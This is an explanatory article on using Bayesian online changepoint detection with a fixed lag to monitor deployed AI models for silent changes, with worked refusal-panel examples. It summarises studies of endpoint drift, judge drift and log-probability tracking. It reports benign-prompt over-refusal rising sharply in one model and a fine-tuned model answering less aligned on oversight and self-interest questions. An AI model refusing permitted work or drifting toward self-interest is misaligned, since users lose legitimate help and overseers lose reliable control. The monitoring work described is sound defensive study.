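# Bayesian online changepoint detection with a fixed lag for monitoring deployed AI models

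## The monitoring problem and the terms it needs

Bayesian online changepoint detection is a statistical method for finding abrupt changes in a stream of data as the data arrive. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) gave it the form most people now use. After every new observation, the method assigns a probability to each possible length of time since the last change. Adams and MacKay tried it on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns and the dates of coal-mining disasters. A later variant adds a fixed lag, which means that it revises each estimate after a set number of further observations.

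People who run or depend on a deployed AI model face the same kind of problem. They can measure some aspect of the model's behaviour every day, but the measurements are noisy, and they want to know soon whether an odd reading is noise or the start of a lasting change.

### Why a model can change while its name stays the same

A developer who uses a hosted language model sends text to an endpoint, a network address that the provider runs, and names the model that should answer. Some of these names are aliases, which can point to different models over time. Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, an alias such as "mistral-medium-latest" moves automatically to each newer model on general release, and the company warns that behaviour may change silently for users of aliases. Its experimental and preview models can change silently whatever name the developer uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists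 three updates between June and October 2026 to the model behind the name "chat-latest".

Pinning an exact version removes that source of change but leaves others. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay fixed for each model ID, but the systems around them can change, including the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, and the sampling logic that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities. Updates to these systems occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) give a longer list for endpoints in general, which includes caching, hardware and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). They point out that an endpoint can pass all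 the ordinary health checks for uptime and speed while its outputs drift. Changes to the operator's own settings can also affect behaviour. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a decline in coding quality that had three causes, one of which was a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text.

Neither the name nor the health checks will reveal such a change, so someone has to measure the behaviour itself, which varies even when nothing has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) distinguish temporary, reversible fluctuations in performance from silent updates, which can alter a model's behaviour permanently. The two are harder to tell apart in practice. In their own trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding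 the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. They may have been right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times and found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another. An unchanged model would therefore sometimes have produced the same pair of results. Repeating the test over the following days would have helped to distinguish a fluctuation from an update.

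### A panel of 100 prompts

The example from here on uses invented numbers. An operator sends the same 100 prompts to a model every day and counts how many it refuses to answer. This unchanging set of prompts is a fixed prompt panel, and the daily count is a behavioural metric, a number computed repeatedly from the model's outputs. The model normally refuses about 4 of the 100 prompts, but after an update it refuses about 10.

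Refusals are a natural thing to count. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) lists refusal behaviour among the properties that should be monitored in a deployed system, and proposes reducing a complicated system to a sequence of scores that one can test repeatedly for shifts in behaviour. Keeping the prompts fixed matters because a count from live traffic would also change when users asked for different things.

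A rise from 4 to 10 percent is easy to miss. Nine prompts in ten still get an answer, so someone reading a handful of transcripts would probably see nothing wrong. But the rise matters because any safety or quality checks the operator ran before the update were on a model that behaved differently.

Suppose that Tuesday's count is 10. If each prompt has an independent 4% chance of a refusal, the binomial distribution (the standard distribution for the number of "yes" results in a fixed number of tries) gives about a 0.7% chance of 10 or more refusals on a normal day, so this happens two or three days a year. With a 10% chance per prompt, it happens on 55% of days. We can't tell from the count alone whether Tuesday is one of the year's few bad days or the first day of a lasting shift. After the update, about one day in five still has 7 refusals or fewer, and on those days the panel looks more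 or less healthy.

### Changepoints, regimes and run lengths

A changepoint is a time at which the process generating the data changes abruptly. A regime is the stretch of data between two changepoints, generated by one fixed process. In the example, the update ends the 4% regime and begins the 10% regime, and the changepoint is the first day of the new regime. A bad day, by contrast, is an unlucky draw within a regime that continues unchanged. Xie makes the same distinction when describing shifts in refusal behaviour as regime changes rather than isolated errors.

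The run length, written r_t, is the number of steps since the last changepoint. If the update takes effect on Tuesday, the run length is 0 on Tuesday, 1 on Wednesday, 2 on Thursday and so on, until another changepoint resets it to 0. The operator sees only counts and has to infer the run length from them.

Bayesian inference does this with three quantities. The prior is the probability of each possibility before the new data arrive. The likelihood is how probable the new data would be if a given possibility were true. The posterior is the probability of each possibility after the data arrive. We calculate it by multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each possibility, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. When the possibilities are the values of r_t, this is the run-length posterior.

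The prior must include a hazard, which is the prior probability that a changepoint occurs at the next step. Adams and MacKay derive the hazard from a distribution over the gaps between changepoints. After g steps, it is the probability that a gap lasts exactly g steps divided by the probability that it lasts at least g. They mostly work with the simplest case, in which gaps follow a geometric distribution with a mean of λ steps and the hazard is 1/λ at every step. An operator who expects an update about every 100 days would set the daily hazard to 1/100, and the method would treat a change tomorrow as equally likely whether the last one came 3 days ago or 300.

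With that hazard, the odds of a change on Tuesday are 1 to 99 before Tuesday's count. This assumes, for simplicity, that the panel was certainly in its normal regime on Monday, that both refusal rates are known, and that at most one change happens during the week. Tuesday's count of exactly 10 refusals is about 29 times as probable under the 10% rate as under the 4% rate. The logarithm of that ratio, about 3.4, is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly one observation favours "changed" over "unchanged". Multiplying the odds by 29 gives about 29 to 99, or a posterior probability of 22%.

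After a count that occurs on fewer than one normal day in a hundred, it is still more than three times as likely that nothing has changed as that something has, because updates are also rare and the prior reflects that.

### Filtering and smoothing

The 22% is a filtered estimate because it uses only the data up to Tuesday to estimate whether the change came on Tuesday. Wednesday's count gives more evidence about Tuesday. If Wednesday also brings 10 refusals, the probability that the change came on Tuesday rises to 87%. If it brings 4, the probability falls to 2%. These revised figures are smoothed estimates. In general, filtering finds the distribution of the current state given everything observed so far, while smoothing uses later observations to improve the estimate of an earlier state (*An Introduction to Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing*, 2024).

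Särkkä (2012), in *Lecture 7*, lists three kinds of smoothing, which differ in the past states they estimate. Fixed-interval smoothing re-estimates every state in a completed stretch of data, fixed-point smoothing repeatedly re-estimates the state at one chosen moment, and fixed-lag smoothing always estimates the state a constant distance in the past. A daily monitor never has a completed stretch of data, so fixed-lag smoothing suits it best. With a lag of ℓ days, the operator on day t estimates the state on day t−ℓ using all the data up to day t. For example, with a lag of three days, the operator estimates Tuesday's state on Friday.

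Adams and MacKay's method is a filter. Byrd, Nghiem and Cao (2017) introduced the lagged version in *Lagged Exact Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Parameter Estimation*, which keeps the forward calculation and adds a backward pass over its results. They object that the filter's changepoints are unstable, because a single outlier can pull the most probable run length down towards zero and a few ordinary observations can send it back up. When they listed the filter's changepoints for the Dow Jones returns, they had to leave out "random jumps that appear to be mistakes from the procedure". The filter's most probable run length was also very unstable on the yearly counts of mining accidents, but a lag of 15 years or more removed the sporadic jumps.

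An estimate is stable in this sense if it does not jump back and forth as data arrive. Leshin and colleagues use "stability" differently, to mean how consistently an endpoint responds to a fixed set of prompts. An estimate can jump around even when the model it tracks is steady. A stable estimate can also be wrong, since a monitor that always reported "no change" would be stable but would miss every change.

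Wednesday's smoothed estimate of 87% uses more data than Tuesday's filtered estimate of 22%, but by Wednesday the filter has that data too. Its run-length posterior rests on the same two counts and, in this example, gives the same 87% to a run length of one day. The lag adds no data that the filter lacks; it only delays the operator's verdict about Tuesday. It is much less clear than plots of smoothed run lengths suggest that this delay leads to better alarms than reading the filter every day and waiting a little longer before raising one.

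### False alarms and delay

To turn probabilities into a monitor, the operator needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. In Xie's formulation, the rule raises an alarm the first time a statistic computed from the scores so far rises above a threshold. Two quantities describe how well the rule works. Both come from the theory of quickest change detection, which *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) surveys.

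A false alarm is an alarm raised before any change has happened. The average run length to false alarm is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. Veeravalli and Banerjee call this the mean time to false alarm, and they call its reciprocal the false alarm rate. The "run length" here is the number of days until an alarm, not r_t. Detection delay is the time from a change to the alarm, so an alarm on the day of the change has a delay of zero.

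Detection delay and the false alarm rate need to be judged together. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that declaring a change before it happens guarantees zero delay but produces a false alarm. Operators would soon ignore a monitor that alarmed every day, however promptly it caught changes, while one that never alarmed would miss every change. Chishti and colleagues faced this tradeoff when they had to choose pass rates for their tests by intuition, because strict thresholds risk many false alarms and lenient ones can hide serious regressions.

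For the panel, the trade-off follows from the binomial distribution. The table shows results for the simplest sensible rule, an alarm whenever one day's count reaches a threshold, with days treated as independent. The figures are calculated from the invented example, not measured on any model.

| Alarm rule | Average run length to false alarm | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 day | 0 days |
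| 8 or more refusals | 21 days | 0.3 days |
| 10 or more refusals | 146 days | 0.8 days |
| 12 or more refusals | about 1,500 days | 2.4 days |
| Never | infinite | infinite |

The delays are short because the shift is large, about three times the usual day-to-day spread of the counts. Smaller shifts take far longer to detect. In an illustration by Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a noisy signal moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, and an algorithm optimal for the problem takes around 500 observations to detect the change. At one panel a day, that would be well over a year.

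A fixed lag is one way to handle this trade-off. The operator waits ℓ more observations before judging a day, which may prevent spurious alarms but delays the response. With a three-day lag, an operator who acts only on the lagged estimate cannot respond to Tuesday's update before Friday, however high Tuesday's count was. The benefit is harder to establish. Byrd and colleagues measured how well the lagged method recovers run lengths and the parameters of each regime, on simulated data and on the stock and mining series. They did not measure false alarms at a matched delay, and there seems to be no published test of the method on a language model's behaviour. Raising the alarm threshold is also a strong alternative. In the table, raising it from 10 refusals to 12 makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds about a day and a half to the average delay.

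## What is measured, and how noisy it is

Besides the refusal count, an operator could feed a changepoint detector the model's accuracy on tasks with known answers, the scores that a second model gives the first model's outputs, statistics from live traffic, or the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens (the words and pieces of words from which it builds text). Ideally the number would move whenever the model's behaviour changed and stay still otherwise, but all five measurements fall short of that in different ways.

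| Input | Change it can reveal | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Gain or loss of ability on the chosen tasks | Sampling noise, server load, faulty answer keys |
| Refusal rate | A stricter or looser policy on the chosen prompts | Borderline prompts, the method of recognising a refusal |
| Scores from a judging model | Changes in quality or tone that no answer key captures | A new version of the judge or of its instructions |
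| Live-traffic statistics | Problems with whatever users actually ask | A different mix of requests, new retrieval or tools |
| Token log probabilities | Almost any change to the weights or serving software | Small numerical differences between servers |

The last column matters for a monitor with a fixed lag because waiting a few days helps only against a disturbance that passes within those days. A new judge or a lasting change in what users ask shifts the metric to a new level and keeps it there, just as a genuine update would. The operator has to rule out such causes while collecting the data, since no detector can do it afterwards from the numbers alone.

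### Task accuracy

LiveNerf is one developer's open project to test Claude Opus 5.5 every day with a fixed set of questions. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) reports the first results. NinjaHawk first asked the model 2,336 benchmark questions in science, mathematics and other subjects, four times each. The model answered about 93% correctly on the first attempt, and it got about 97% of the questions either right all four times or wrong all four times. These questions are little use for detecting a small change, so the daily panel consists of 78 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, plus 12 control questions.

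Over the first ten days the model answered 58.4% of the panel correctly. The next two ten-day windows differed from that baseline by +0.7 and −1.5 points, each with a standard error of 1.8 points, so neither is evidence of a change.

The standard error also gives an estimate of the noise in a single day's score. If days are independent and equally noisy, with standard deviation σ, the difference between two ten-day averages has a variance of σ²/10 + σ²/10 = σ²/5. The square root of this variance is the standard error, 1.8 points, so σ = 1.8 × √5, or about 4 points. Daily scores of 54% and 62% would both be ordinary.

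A standard deviation of four points is less than a binomial distribution would give. If the project asked each question once a day and every question had the same 58.4% chance of a correct answer, the standard deviation would be 5.6 points. But questions differ in difficulty, and one that the model nearly always gets right adds little to the daily variation. Prompts in the panel of 100 can differ in the same way, although the calculations so far gave each one a 4% chance of a refusal. If the model instead always refuses two of the prompts, refuses another four half the time and never refuses the rest, the average is still 4 refusals a day. But the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, and a count of 10 cannot occur unless those probabilities change. It is safer to estimate the noise from repeated runs of the panel than from a formula.

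NinjaHawk estimates that a ten-day window can reliably reveal only changes of about 6.6 points or more. NinjaHawk also made deliberate changes to test whether the panel would detect them. Reducing the model's reasoning effort from high to low cut accuracy by 8.3 points (standard error 4.5) and output tokens by 62%. Substituting the older Opus 5 cut accuracy by 3.8 points (standard error 6.3) and output tokens by about 23%, so accuracy could not reliably distinguish the two models in that test. Output length is probably a better input than accuracy for detecting an unannounced cut in reasoning effort, although shorter answers are not necessarily worse.

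NinjaHawk audited 80 of the questions and found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 questions that were ambiguous. A wrong key does less harm in monitoring than it would in a ranking of models, because the same key applies every day. But it makes the direction of a shift unreliable, since a model that improves can lose points.

A fixed version of a model may also do better at some times of the week than at others. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score had no long-term trend, but regular daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of its variation and together moved it by about 14% of the full scale from trough to peak. Tschisgale and Wulff hypothesize that server load is the cause,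 because providers may run a model with less computation when demand is high. Although the cycles were measured on a single problem, a panel can be run at the same hour every day at no extra cost, which should remove most of a daily cycle. A weekly cycle would remain, and it would not average out over LiveNerf's ten-day windows because they do not contain whole weeks, so 14-day windows would be better.

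Some trackers already run a changepoint detector on such scores. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* describes one such tracker, a public board that retests models on coding every four hours and on reasoning and tool use every day.

### Refusal rates

A refusal rate can reveal a change of policy that leaves the model's abilities untouched. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 prompts about biological research, with five trials of each. Refusals of benign prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6% with version 4.7. Refusals of dual-use prompts, whose answers could also serve a harmful purpose, had already reached 100%, so a panel of only those prompts would have missed the change. Prompts that the model always or never refuses can reveal a policy change in only one direction.

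Results on borderline prompts can move in both directions, but they are also the noisiest. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that asks several models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. On 5.55% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused in some rounds and complied in others.

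When refusals of abortion-related pages rose in September 2025, Dai and colleagues ran four of the prompts another 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time, explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times, and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had recorded no refusal of that page. With one run per round, a page refused at that rate will look permitted about a quarter of the time. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) relies on the same randomness in logs of real conversations, where a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers near-identical prompts.

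A large change on one topic can also have little effect on the overall rate. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%. With roughly ten pages per topic, that is about four more refusals out of 3,121 pages, which would raise the overall rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Tracking each topic separately makes the jump obvious, but each rate is then based on only about ten pages, and a false alarm can occur in any of the 421 topics.

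Dai and colleagues identify refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", using lists they compiled from each model's first round. If an update changed only how a model worded its refusals, the refusal rate would appear to fall. In GPT-4.1's first round, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text, so from 15 August the researchers shortened such texts and tried again. This correction was sensible, but it changed the measurement partway through the series, and a detector could flag that as a change in the model.

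A refusal rate also doesn't measure what the model says when it answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes a broader statistic, the share of requests for which two versions of a model produce different types of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a person. The paper notes that this statistic still misses changes in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same.

### Scores from a judging model

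For qualities without an answer key, such as relevance or tone, operators often ask another language model to score the outputs. The scores then depend on this judge as well as the monitored model, and the judge's provider can change it too. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a production monitor for search and recommendation systems, names a silent change of judge as one of the monitor's two main long-term risks.

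The effect of changing the judge is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma model was stricter by 0.3 standard deviations on a constructed set of proposals, but by only 0.1 on a wider pool, where the difference could be due to chance. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. After a change like Mistral's, the monitor would receive unusually steady scores that no longer distinguished good outputs from bad ones.

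*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem with anchors, a fixed set of human-labeled examples that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored product cannot affect these examples, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini model to another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li made the scoring prompt stricter, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. But the anchors have to detect a change in the judge before the main monitor does, or the operator will blame the product first.

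Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on anchors are enough to show whether a new judge has shifted its scores, reordered the items or stopped distinguishing between them. Their Gemma result shows that anchors can exaggerate a shift. An operator who can host an open-weight judge and keep its weights and instructions fixed avoids most of the problem.

### Testing the instrument on an unchanged model

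With a fixed judge, most of the remaining noise comes from the monitored model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured that noise before looking for any change. By "disposition" Kaplan means a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it accepts human oversight, refuses harmful requests or tries to expand its own resources. Kaplan calls the last of these self-interest and tests it with 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. A separate model judges whether each answer is aligned.

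Kaplan ran every configuration twice without changing anything, so any difference between the two runs was noise. Kaplan calls this comparison the null test. Across 40 configurations, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40, as expected by chance.

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level, which is 2.8 standard errors. For a Qwen model that reasoned before answering, it was about 3 points on self-interest. It was 6.5 to 11 points for the Qwen model with reasoning switched off and for a Llama model. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift requires four times as many questions. Paraphrases don't count as new questions,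 because a model tends to answer them similarly. The harmful-request test, which most resembles a refusal panel, had 35 questions and could detect only changes of 11 points or more.

The same rule gives LiveNerf a resolution of about 5 points for a ten-day window. NinjaHawk's figure of 6.6 is higher partly because LiveNerf requires 99% confidence.

The judge accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in Kaplan's comparisons, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same answers. Adding questions would therefore improve precision much more than finding a better judge. For rare behaviours, Kaplan calculated that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

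The null test may understate the noise for someone monitoring a hosted endpoint. The same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as large as the smallest drift the test could detect, and a customer usually can't choose the server. The null test should therefore use runs from different days.

Even a precise test can miss a change if it is run under the wrong settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen on medical advice, 75% of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest score was indistinguishable from that of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. A panel should use the deployment's reasoning setting, and ideally a second panel should run with reasoning off.

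### Live-traffic statistics

Live traffic covers whatever users ask, including prompts that nobody thought to put in a fixed panel. It requires no extra queries, and its volume makes sampling noise small. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), the usual tools are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the Population Stability Index, which compares the shares of traffic in each of several categories.

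These tools detect that something in the traffic has changed but not what. The possible sources of drift that Xie lists are the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback, the refusal policy and the mix of prompts, which the panel holds fixed. Harder prompts alone can lower a score. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulated rising risk by introducing harder prompts from step 200 onwards, and a language model's measured performance fell although the model did not change.

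A change in the mix of requests can have a large effect on the refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 40% of borderline ones. If borderline requests grow from 8% to 23% of traffic, the refusal rate rises from about 4% to about 10%, the same increase as after the update in the example. If the new users stay, the rise will last, and the detector will confirm it however long the lag is.

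Comparing similar requests reduces the problem. An operator could sort requests by topic and compare refusal rates within each topic, or match near-identical prompts, as Kireyev did to estimate how refusals affect users. But matching leaves out every request without a close counterpart, and those may be the requests that make live traffic worth monitoring.

There is also little evidence on how well such monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live production.

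### Token log probabilities

All of these inputs depend on the text the model writes. Before producing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest few. These log probabilities are a more direct input. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to check whether an endpoint has changed.

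Their query could hardly be smaller. The prompt is the single letter "x", and the request is for one token of output together with its log probabilities. The numbers vary slightly even when the model is the same, because other requests processed in the same batch and differences between servers affect the arithmetic. So the method collects N replies from each of two periods and compares averages. If āᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first period, b̄ᵢ its average in the second, and n the number of different tokens seen, the test statistic is

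S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

Each reply lists only the top few tokens, so a token may be missing from some replies. When a reply lacks the token, the method uses the lowest value listed in that reply, because the missing value cannot be higher.

A permutation test checks whether S is too large to be noise. It pools all 2N replies, then repeatedly shuffles them into two groups of N and recalculates S. If nothing changed between the periods, it makes no difference which period a reply came from, and the real S should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one.

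Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the test could detect. It contains 290 altered models, 58 variants of each of five open-weight models. Some variants were trained further for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others had about a thousandth or more of their weights removed, or had random noise added to their weights. The comparison included two existing methods: a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and Model Equality Testing, which compares the distributions of longer text answers. The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

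| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, in and out | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the table does not establish that log probabilities are more accurate than algebra questions across all kinds of change. The difference in cost is beyond doubt. At 14 cents a year, anyone can afford to sample every hour. (The prices assume one sample an hour, while a full test uses ten from each period.)

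Chauvin and colleagues then sampled 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each hour, they calculated S for two adjacent windows of 24 samples. They recorded a change when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Such a strict threshold makes sense without ground truth, but smaller changes probably went uncounted. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of those that declined said it makes changes regularly.

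Log probability tracking can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change matters. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, which few users would notice. In one of the suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The size of a change also depends on how it is measured. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) uses two measures of how far an endpoint has moved and finds that they can rank the same snapshots differently. Tracking can also miss important changes, because a provider could change the length of answers without affecting the first token.

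The other limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that needs only the output tokens. It depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most probable token. For most prompts, one token is clearly the most probable, so a small change in the model does not affect the output. For a few prompts, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are practically tied, and tiny numerical differences decide which one appears. A slight change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

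Border inputs are easy to find. The method tries short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one output. It found at least one for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On a version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while Model Equality Testing, run at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67 a year. The models and variants differed slightly from the earlier ones, but the result suggests that Model Equality Testing scored 0.670 in the table partly because it was run at temperature 1.

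Both methods are most useful when every request goes to the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the harder case in which a provider quietly sends only a fraction of requests to a cheaper substitute. It looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that endpoints built for agents often return only a structured action, such as a tool call, which makes the wording an unreliable signal.

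### How often endpoints change

The hourly watch also provides an estimate of the hazard, which the Bayesian method needs. The ten providers' rows add up to 37 changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. This is a hazard of about 1 in 10,000 per hour, or 1 in 420 per day. If changes occur independently, the yearly rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.2 because of chance alone.

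The B3IT study provides a second estimate, based on daily samples that Chauvin and colleagues took from 53 endpoints for 23 days. They used a form of persistence rule, counting a change only if the signal stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. A provider's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes, in which the provider redirected one Mistral model's name to an entirely different Mistral model.

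| Endpoints | Changes | Endpoint-years | Daily hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 189, log probabilities | 37 | 42.8 | 1 in 420 |
| Fireworks only | 9 | 4.1 | 1 in 170 |
| OpenAI only | 0 | 6.9 | probably below 1 in 840 |
| 53 endpoints, border inputs | 8 | 3.3 | 1 in 150 |

The last figure is, if anything, too low, because a change in the first or last few days could not meet the four-day condition. Correcting for this raises it to roughly 1 in 100. The choice of endpoints may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since the second study favoured cheap ones. Differences between providers are just as large, so an operator should start from the record of the provider in question. An alias will change more often than any of these figures suggest.

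The hazard does not have to be exact. The example used 1 in 100, which gave a 22% probability of a change after Tuesday's 10 refusals. With 1 in 420, the probability is 6%. On the log scale, the lower hazard subtracts about 1.4 from the evidence for a change. An average day's count after the update adds about 3.4, so less than half a day of data makes up the difference. On a noisier metric, where each day adds less, making up the same difference would take several days.

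A larger uncertainty is that these figures include every change big enough to disturb the first token, whether or not it affects refusals. The appropriate hazard for a refusal monitor is lower, perhaps much lower, but there seems to be no published estimate of the share of endpoint changes that alter refusal behaviour.

### Choosing an input

For an operator who cares about refusals, a fixed panel of prompts is the best main input, because it measures refusals directly and the mix of prompts cannot shift. The panel should include prompts that the model always refuses, sometimes refuses and never refuses. It should run at the same hour every day, with a fixed rule for recognising refusals. Running it for a few weeks before monitoring begins would let the operator measure the noise level instead of relying on the binomial estimate.

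Log probabilities or border inputs are worth adding as a second signal. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five endpoint changes affects refusals. The daily hazard for a shift in refusals is then about 1 in 2,100, and Tuesday's 10 refusals raise the probability of a shift to only about 1%. If the second signal shows that the endpoint changed on Tuesday, the prior probability of a shift in refusals becomes 20%, and the same 10 refusals raise it to 88%. Reaching that probability with a fixed lag alone would mean waiting for more panels, whereas a day of hourly one-token queries costs a small fraction of a cent.

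## Computing the run-length posterior

The estimates for Tuesday and Wednesday assumed that both refusal rates were known and that the rate changed at most once in the week. In practice, an operator knows neither the new rate nor the number of changes, and the algorithm of Adams and MacKay does not require them. It keeps one hypothesis for every possible run length and estimates the current rate under each hypothesis using only the data in that run.

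Fearnhead and Liu (2007), in *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems*, developed an algorithm similar to Adams and MacKay's, but theirs tracks the time of the last changepoint instead of the number of steps since then. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, credit the two pairs with working independently.

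### One step of the algorithm

Let J_t(r) be the joint probability of a run length of r at step t and the observed data up to step t. If a regime begins with the first observation, J_0(0) = 1. The algorithm then performs five operations for each new observation x_t.

The algorithm first calculates a predictive probability p_t(r) for every run length r that was possible at the previous step. This is the probability of x_t given only the r observations just before it. When r = 0, there are no observations to condition on, so p_t(0) comes from the prior alone.

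Next come the growth probabilities, for the case in which the regime continues and the run gets one step longer:

J_t(r+1) = J_{t−1}(r) × p_t(r) × (1 − H).

H is the hazard, here constant. The changepoint probability covers the case in which the run ends and the run length drops to 0:

J_t(0) = Σ_r J_{t−1}(r) × p_t(r) × H.

This formula sums over the previous run lengths because any run can end, whereas a run length of r+1 can only follow a run length of r. Merging histories that have the same current run length makes the method computationally practical. The number of possible histories doubles at every step, since each step either has a changepoint or does not, but the number of run lengths rises by only one.

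Normalisation turns the joint probabilities into the run-length posterior:

P(r_t = r | x_1, …, x_t) = J_t(r) / Σ_s J_t(s).

The last operation updates the sufficient statistics, the few numbers that contain all the information in a run's data about its parameters. For yes-or-no data, such as whether a model refuses a prompt, two numbers are enough. The prior for the refusal probability is a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, and the predicted probability of a refusal is α/(α+β). A refusal adds 1 to α and an answer adds 1 to β. The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), makes every refusal rate equally likely. After three answers and no refusals, it becomes Beta(1,4), so the predicted probability of a refusal on the next prompt is 1/5.

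For a panel of n prompts with x refusals, the update likewise adds x to α and n−x to β. The predictive probability is C(n,x) × B(α+x, β+n−x) / B(α,β), where C(n,x) is the number of ways to choose x prompts from n and B is the beta function. Like the binomial estimate, this formula overstates the noise of a panel whose prompts differ. Other metrics need a different prior and likelihood, but the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

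The joint probabilities shrink with every observation and eventually become too small for a computer to represent. Gundersen, in *Implementing Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoids this by storing their logarithms.

### Why one cell never moves

The obvious quantity for an alarm to read is P(r_t = 0), the probability that a changepoint has just occurred. In the original indexing above, it is useless when the hazard is constant. The growth and changepoint formulas multiply the same terms, J_{t−1}(r) × p_t(r), by 1−H and by H. If S is the sum of those terms over all r, the growth probabilities add up to (1−H)S and the changepoint probability is HS. Therefore

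P(r_t = 0 | x_1, …, x_t) = HS / [HS + (1−H)S] = H.

With a hazard of 1/100, the posterior probability of a run length of zero is 1% whether the day has 4 refusals or 100.

The algorithm is nevertheless correct. In the original indexing, r_t = 0 means that a regime has ended with x_t and the next observation will begin another. No data from the new regime exist yet, so the probability that r_t = 0 stays at H. Adams and MacKay wanted to predict the next observation, which requires giving a new regime that probability. The problem arises only when someone sets an alarm threshold on it.

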